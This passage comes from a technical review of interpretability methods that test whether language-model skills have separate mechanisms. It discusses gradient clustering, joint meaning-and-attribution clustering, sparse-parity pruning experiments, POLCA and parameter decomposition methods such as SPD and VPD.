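The labels are tentative because language models wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 50% in Pythia-160M passed the interpretability test. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output, either. But DCD-Cluster, which uses a different kind of attribution, also split GPT-2's IOI prompts roughly by name order, but it put both orders in the same cluster in Qwen and Llama.

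Whether GPT-2 has two mechanisms for the two name orders depends on the test. In experiments by Rai and colleagues, the circuit for prompts with the correct name second scored 0.55 on prompts with the correct name first, close to the 0.59 of the circuit dedicated to them. The circuit for prompts with the correct name first scored only 0.52 on the other order, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.85. So one circuit roughly covers both orders, while the other covers only its own. An algorithm that has to assign every prompt to one cluster can't represent this kind of partial containment.

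### Grouping by meaning and grouping by computation

People judge clusters by the meaning of their text, and usually hope that predictions with similar meanings have similar mechanisms. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) compared meaning and mechanism directly in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They gave Qwen3-8B 300 ambiguous factual questions and sampled 500 different answers to each. They then described every answer with a list of attributions and with an embedding, a vector from a separate model that represents the answer's meaning.

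The attributions come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. For each feature active in the question, Cho and colleagues estimated its effect on the score of each token in the answer, then averaged these effects. All 500 answers follow the same question, so each feature has the same strength for every answer, and only the gradients differ. The attributions leave out features that become active in the answer itself.

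Running k-means on the embeddings could produce clusters that were compact and well separated in meaning but poorly separated in attributions. Clusters made from the attributions could have the opposite problem. Answers with similar meanings therefore don't always have similar attributions, or vice versa.

For one of their questions, about who sang a song about God being one of us, the model invented many singers, but the coarsest clusters didn't group the answers by singer. One cluster contained answers that named a solo artist and put the song title in bold, another had answers that named a group and listed its members, and the third had plainly formatted answers. The attributions measure effects on the tokens of each answer, so answers with the same formatting and phrasing will tend to have similar attributions. QDG has a similar problem with samples that have the same correct token.

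Cho and colleagues' own method forms clusters from both descriptions at once by minimizing

H + β(γD_e + (1 − γ)D_a)

H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which rises when there are more clusters or their sizes are more even. D_e is the average squared distance between an answer's embedding and the centre of its cluster, and D_a is a similar distance for attributions. A larger β tends to produce more and tighter clusters, and γ sets the balance between meaning and attributions. The algorithm starts with one cluster and splits it whenever the improved fit outweighs the increase in entropy. The researcher chooses β instead of the number of clusters, which has much the same effect.

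They report that this method had the lowest combined distance in 94% of comparisons with k-means on one description alone. This is not very surprising, because the combined distance is part of what their method minimizes. The two distances are also on different scales. At β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the average D_e was 0.18 and the average D_a was 9.15, so meaning contributed only about 2% of the combined distance. The joint clusters probably follow the attributions much more closely than an equal weighting suggests.

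Their steering experiment provides better evidence because it changes the model's internal activations and measures the effect. For each cluster, they took the answer closest to its centre and selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions. They scaled these features up or down at the positions and layers where they were active in the question. At a strength of +1, features supporting the answer doubled and those opposing it went to zero. At −1, the reverse happened. They measured how the scores of the tokens in the cluster's answers changed.

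There were two comparisons. One took its features from a random answer in the same joint cluster, and the other from the central answer of a cluster based only on meaning. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the results were:

| Source of the features | Change in score at −1 | Change in score at +1 | Rank correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central answer of a joint cluster | −1.80 | +0.63 | 0.32 |
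| Random answer from the same cluster | −1.13 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| Central answer of a meaning-only cluster | −0.38 | −0.51 | −0.02 |

Across the nine settings tested, the rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.35 for the joint clusters and between −0.13 and 0.05 for the meaning-only clusters. Features that matter for one answer therefore tend to matter for other answers with similar attributions, but apparently not for answers that only have similar meanings. This supports grouping by internal computation, but nobody has run an equivalent test on QDG clusters.

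The effects are still modest, and a central answer should represent its cluster better than a random member almost by definition. In one cluster that Cho and colleagues examined in detail, about who funded a television show's renovations, features from the central answer raised the scores of other answers by 0.60, compared with 0.07 for features from a random member. But suppressing the random member's features lowered the scores more, by 0.33 compared with 0.19 for the central answer's.

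The experiment also doesn't include clusters based only on attributions, so it can't show whether adding meaning helped. The score compares an answer's tokens with the average over the model's whole vocabulary, not with the answers in other clusters, so features that make any fluent answer to the question more likely would raise the score for every cluster. Steering would have to change a cluster's answers more than it changes answers in other clusters, or in a random group of the same size, to show that the cluster has its own mechanism.

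## Whether skills occupy separate parameters

Gradient clustering works best if each skill has its own parameters. Samples that depend on different skills then have perpendicular gradients, and the affinity matrix separates into clean blocks.

Shared weights make the blocks less distinct. If half of each gradient's squared length comes from weights that every prediction uses, and the gradients point in the same direction on those weights, the gradients of otherwise unrelated samples have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

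However, a skill can have its own gradient direction without having its own weights. Suppose the loss for one skill depends on w₁ + w₂ and the loss for another on w₁ − w₂. Both skills use both weights, so setting w₁ to zero would damage both. But their gradients point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so QDG could separate them perfectly. Clustering needs skills to have nearly perpendicular gradient directions, no matter how many neurons or layers each direction involves.

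Experiments that remove neurons therefore can't settle whether skills have separate directions, because they test whether skills use separate neurons, which is a stricter condition.

### Skills built from other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied whether one can make a model that has only a few of a general model's skills. They needed a task in which some skills depend on others, so they extended multitask sparse parity to allow several control bits to be on at once. No two subtasks share a task bit, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits of the subtasks whose control bits are on.

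Suppose there are three subtasks, which use task bits 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the input is

110 101100011

The control bits select subtasks 1 and 2. Their six task bits are 101100, which contain three 1s, so the answer is 1. The network could also solve the subtasks separately, getting 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and then take the parity of those two answers.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on equal amounts of four four-bit subtasks and the combination of all four, which requires the parity of 16 bits. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the combination within two billion samples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combination alone learned it within two billion samples, even though every sample was an example of it instead of one in five.

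Their explanation is that the first layer solves the four subtasks and the second combines the answers, so the network never has to learn a 16-bit parity directly. Fewer networks with only one hidden layer learned the combination from the mixture (19 of 40), and they learned it much more slowly. But they still did better than networks trained on the combination alone, so the mixture must also help in some other way.

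The order of learning doesn't fit the 2023 theory, in which only frequency matters. All five kinds of sample were equally common, but the networks learned the combination last. If the explanation is right, each combined sample depends on at least five skills: the four subtasks and the step that joins them. QDG might well put these samples in a cluster of their own. The cluster would look coherent, but it wouldn't show that the model was reusing the skills behind four other clusters.

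Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether natural tasks have equally strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't have to train on a broad collection of text first.

### Removing neurons to isolate a skill

They then checked whether skills were in separate neurons. The networks for this test learned two unrelated families of subtasks. One consisted of subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and their combination, and the other of subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and their combination. They measured how much removing each hidden neuron changed the loss on the first combination, then removed neurons one after another, starting with the least important.

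If each family had its own neurons, this procedure would delete the second family and leave the first intact. Instead, performance on the first combination tended to fall quickly. Another 1,000 training steps could restore it in a smaller network. That is too few steps to learn it from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have remained. But even after the heaviest pruning that the first combination could survive, a little retraining could often recover some of the second too.

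The overlap depended heavily on the network's random starting point, and in some networks the families were separate enough for pruning to eliminate the second one for good. It was also avoidable. The researchers trained the networks further on the first combination with a penalty on

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

where each group g contains the incoming and outgoing weights of one neuron, along with its bias. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing the first combination, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning. Ordinary training evidently gives a network no reason to keep unrelated skills in separate neurons, even when it could.

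In the language-model experiment, Michaud and colleagues tried to prune Llama-3.2-1B while keeping its ability to predict Python code. They estimated each MLP neuron's importance for Python and removed the least important ones. The loss rose quickly even when they removed fairly few, but retraining on Python soon brought it down again. Surprisingly, after a moderate amount of retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing those with the lowest importance scores. They conclude that the model doesn't seem to have distinct "Python" neurons, or at least none that their scores could identify.

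This is weak evidence about individual skills. Predicting Python must require many skills, and predicting ordinary text requires some of the same ones, such as closing brackets and continuing lists. The importance scores correlated only moderately with the true effects of removal, and retraining may have repaired the damage from a bad choice of neurons. The researchers also didn't measure what the pruned language models could still do outside Python.

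They end with the more basic question of whether a general model is a large collection of task-specific circuits or a single unified algorithm. If it is a collection, it should be possible to extract the circuits for a particular job. If it is a single algorithm, narrow models may never match general ones. That would also be a problem for QDG, since there would be few separate skills for its clusters to match.

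Learning curves can't show whether skills occupy separate parameters. On the original parity task, each subtask's loss drops at its own time, as if the skills were independent. But *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* points out that skills in an ordinary network are not decoupled. It suggests that the network learns common skills so much faster than rare ones that it nearly finishes one before making much progress on the next. Skills that share parameters could therefore look separate because the network learns them in stages.

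### POLCA and predictions that need several skills

POLCA is the method that recovered carrying in three-digit addition. Between two consecutive saved copies of the model, Kangaslahti and colleagues approximate the change in loss on example x by adding up contributions from different directions in parameter space:

ΔL(x) ≈ Σ_b (b · g_x)(b · Δθ)

Here g_x is the gradient on that example, Δθ is the change in the parameters, and b runs over a set of perpendicular directions. The full method also corrects for curvature. Adding up a direction's contributions over training gives each example a loss curve for that direction, and the algorithm clusters the curves for each direction separately.

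For example, suppose movement along b₁ improves the addition of tens digits and movement along b₂ improves carrying. Over some period, the changes in loss might be:

| Digit to predict | Along b₁ | Along b₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 in 268 + 157 = 425 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| The first 1 after the 4 in 261 + 154 = 415 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| The first 6 in 371 + 255 = 626 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

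The first digit needs both skills. Clustering groups it with the second digit along b₁ and with the third along b₂. The totals are all different, so they would show neither connection.

The real experiment used a three-layer model with 9 million parameters. Every 200 training steps, the researchers added the direction in which the overall loss curved most sharply, provided it was perpendicular to the earlier ones. This gave them 50 directions. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, they dropped the digits whose loss had risen along it, nearly half of the 5,000 on average. Unlike QDG's clustering algorithm, theirs, HDBSCAN, can leave outliers unassigned.

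They scored each method by the highest share of carries in any of its clusters:

| What the algorithm clustered | Highest share of carries |
|---|---|
| Loss curves | 0.51 |
| Changes in loss | 0.52 |
| Loss changes due to individual parameters | 0.79 |
| Loss changes along POLCA's directions | 0.97 |

With random digits, a carry reaches the tens or hundreds place a little under half the time, so one would expect a share of about 0.51 from a cluster that only picked out a digit position. The last two rows are the most relevant to QDG. Carrying stood out more clearly along directions that combine many parameters than in individual parameters, as one would expect if the skill has its own direction but shares its weights with other skills.

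Taking the highest share favors methods that produce many clusters, and POLCA produces a new set for every direction. But the result doesn't depend entirely on searching all those clusters. One of the top two directions had a cluster of digits in the thousands place, and the other had a cluster in which 90% of the digits involved a carry.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They started with 30 directions and kept 26. Of these, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label, meaning that one or two part-of-speech tags described 70% of its samples. One cluster, for example, contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The test is lenient because a direction passes if just one of its clusters fits a simple label.

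Along one direction, the loss on one cluster tended to rise when the loss on another fell. One cluster contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". The other contained similar-looking noun phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. The two uses therefore seem to require opposite changes along the same direction, so their gradients there would be opposite and QDG would separate the samples.

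Many of POLCA's curves change suddenly while the ordinary loss curves stay smooth. The researchers interpret a sudden change as a sign of a discrete concept that the model either knows or doesn't. But the parameter change Δθ is the same for every example. If the parameters move quickly along b for a while, the loss changes at the same time on every example with a gradient in that direction. Some of these shared jumps could therefore come from the optimizer's path through parameter space, without any skill appearing suddenly.

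### Decomposing parameters instead of sorting samples

A more radical alternative splits up the model itself. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a vector with one entry for every parameter. A model's knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons scattered over several layers, but one such vector could still contain all of it. Removing that vector from the model's weights should change the predictions that need the fact and no others.

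Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) learns a set of vectors that add up to the model's parameters. For each input, it selects the few vectors with the largest attributions and trains them to reproduce the model's output on their own. It also penalizes vectors that involve more layers or more complicated matrices than necessary.

A decomposition can represent a polygenic sample because it records how much of each skill the sample uses. In a model with two parameters, for example, adding digits might have the direction (1, 0) and carrying the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two skills would share the first parameter, and their directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

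| Sample | Strength of adding | Strength of carrying | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Carrying only | 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Both | 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) |

The third sample has a cosine of 0.89 with each of the others. A hard clustering loses at least one of those connections, while the decomposition stores the sample's strengths, (1, 1). For ten skills, the decomposition needs ten directions, but a clustering would need 175 clusters to give every combination of up to three skills its own cluster.

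The method has to learn these directions from the data, and any two different directions in this plane could reproduce all three gradients. A sparse decomposition picks the right pair because the first two samples then need only one direction each. If the model always used both skills together in equal amounts, the decomposition would merge them into one. So the method also needs some samples that use each skill without the other.

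The numbers in this example are gradients, and L3D, the method Chrisman and colleagues tested on toy networks, also decomposes gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that APD and its successors reconstruct the weights themselves. They therefore avoid some of QDG's problems with confident predictions.

L3D can recover skills that share parameters, at least in a toy network. Chrisman and colleagues trained a network to turn ten inputs into ten weighted sums through only five hidden units, so the computations for different inputs had to overlap. L3D found ten directions, each strongly corresponding to one input, and had a reconstruction error of 6.4%. The weights they read off these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92).

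The researchers also tried the method on one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories. One of the 100 directions mainly affected the model's prediction of the word after "Thank", and another affected its prediction of the name after "Lily and". The reconstruction error was 40%, so the directions missed a lot of what was in the gradients. Each token used ten directions on average, but only because the researchers had set that number in advance.

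### Decomposing a whole language model

APD is impractical for language models because every vector it learns takes as much memory as the entire model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces smaller. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece reads its input along one direction, V_c, and writes its output along another, U_c. Describing a piece of a 512 × 2,048 matrix therefore takes 2,560 numbers instead of about a million.

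A second network estimates each piece's causal importance, g, for each input. During training, SPD multiplies every piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Another penalty keeps the importances as low as possible. In the addition example, the importances of the adding and carrying pieces would be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for the three samples. Shrinking or removing the carrying piece shouldn't change the output for the first sample.

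Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be a much weaker test. A decomposition could have a separate piece for every training sample and reproduce every output perfectly without describing anything in the model, much like a clustering with one sample per cluster. Removing only some of the unimportant pieces would detect this, because the remaining pieces made for other samples would interfere with the prediction.

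SPD's developers tried it only on toy networks. It was later applied to one layer of GPT-2 Small, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a whole language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most, and trains the pieces so that removing that combination does less damage.

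The model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on part of The Pile. It is close to Pythia-70M in size and training data, which makes it the most useful comparison for QDG. The decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces, and an average of 205 of them are important at each token.

A prediction that uses 205 pieces doesn't necessarily use 205 skills, because each piece belongs to a single weight matrix and a skill may need many pieces in several layers. The researchers developed a way to group pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because most pieces were interpretable on their own. Still, if the pieces are real, a typical prediction depends on many parts of the model that other predictions don't need.

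The pieces in attention layers usually involve several heads, so a mechanism can have its own direction without having its own head. In some decompositions, though, a single piece took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along V_c and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this sharing.

The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats. With random removals, the decomposed model's loss is 2.84. With only the important pieces, it is 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12% of its training. These results are reasonable for a decomposition of every layer at once, but the decomposition loses a lot of the model's performance.

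The worst-case removals are more of a problem. The researchers measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces severely disrupts the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because a search can add up many tiny accidental effects that would almost never coincide otherwise. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

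The researchers also edited one piece of the model by hand to make the model more likely to predict "o" as part of an emoticon. The edit worked, but they chose this behaviour because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted exclusively to emoticons. Most behaviours may not have their own pieces.

### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) extended parameter decomposition to individual weight matrices in larger models. Its method, ASPD, ties each piece of a matrix to a feature of the model's activations, and the piece is active only when the feature is. ASPD learns the pieces by reproducing the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

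They compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four examples that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. On the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, ASPD scored 62% and VPD scored 20%. VPD's pieces also tended to be active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

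ASPD's pieces are easier to interpret but weaker evidence that the model keeps its skills separate. Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that the model withstand arbitrary removals of inactive pieces, because it gave mixed or negative results in their tests. They also fixed the average number of active pieces at 32 per token. A sparse, readable description of a matrix may therefore reflect how the method divides the computation more than how the model does.

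| Method | What it splits | Largest test by its developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLCA | Changes in loss during training | A 40-million-parameter model | Needs many saved copies and expensive curvature calculations |
| L3D | Gradients of individual samples | One attention block of an 8-million-parameter model | Leaves a large reconstruction error |
| APD | All the weights together | Toy networks | Each component is as large as the model |
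| SPD | Each weight matrix | Toy networks | Random removals can miss harmful combinations |
| VPD | Each weight matrix | A whole 67-million-parameter model | Fails under a longer search for harmful removals |
| ASPD | One weight matrix, together with activations | One matrix from an 8-billion-parameter model | Doesn't require inactive pieces to be removable |

None of these methods has been used to test QDG's clusters directly, but VPD would allow one to run QDG on the same 67-million-parameter model and check whether the samples in each cluster depend on the same pieces. The gradients for 10,000 samples would take up about 1.1 TB, not much more than in the original experiment. If predictions of commas after dates shared most of their important pieces, that would be good evidence of a common mechanism. If they shared only the pieces in the last layer that raise the probability of a comma,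 the cluster would probably reflect the shared answer more than a shared mechanism.
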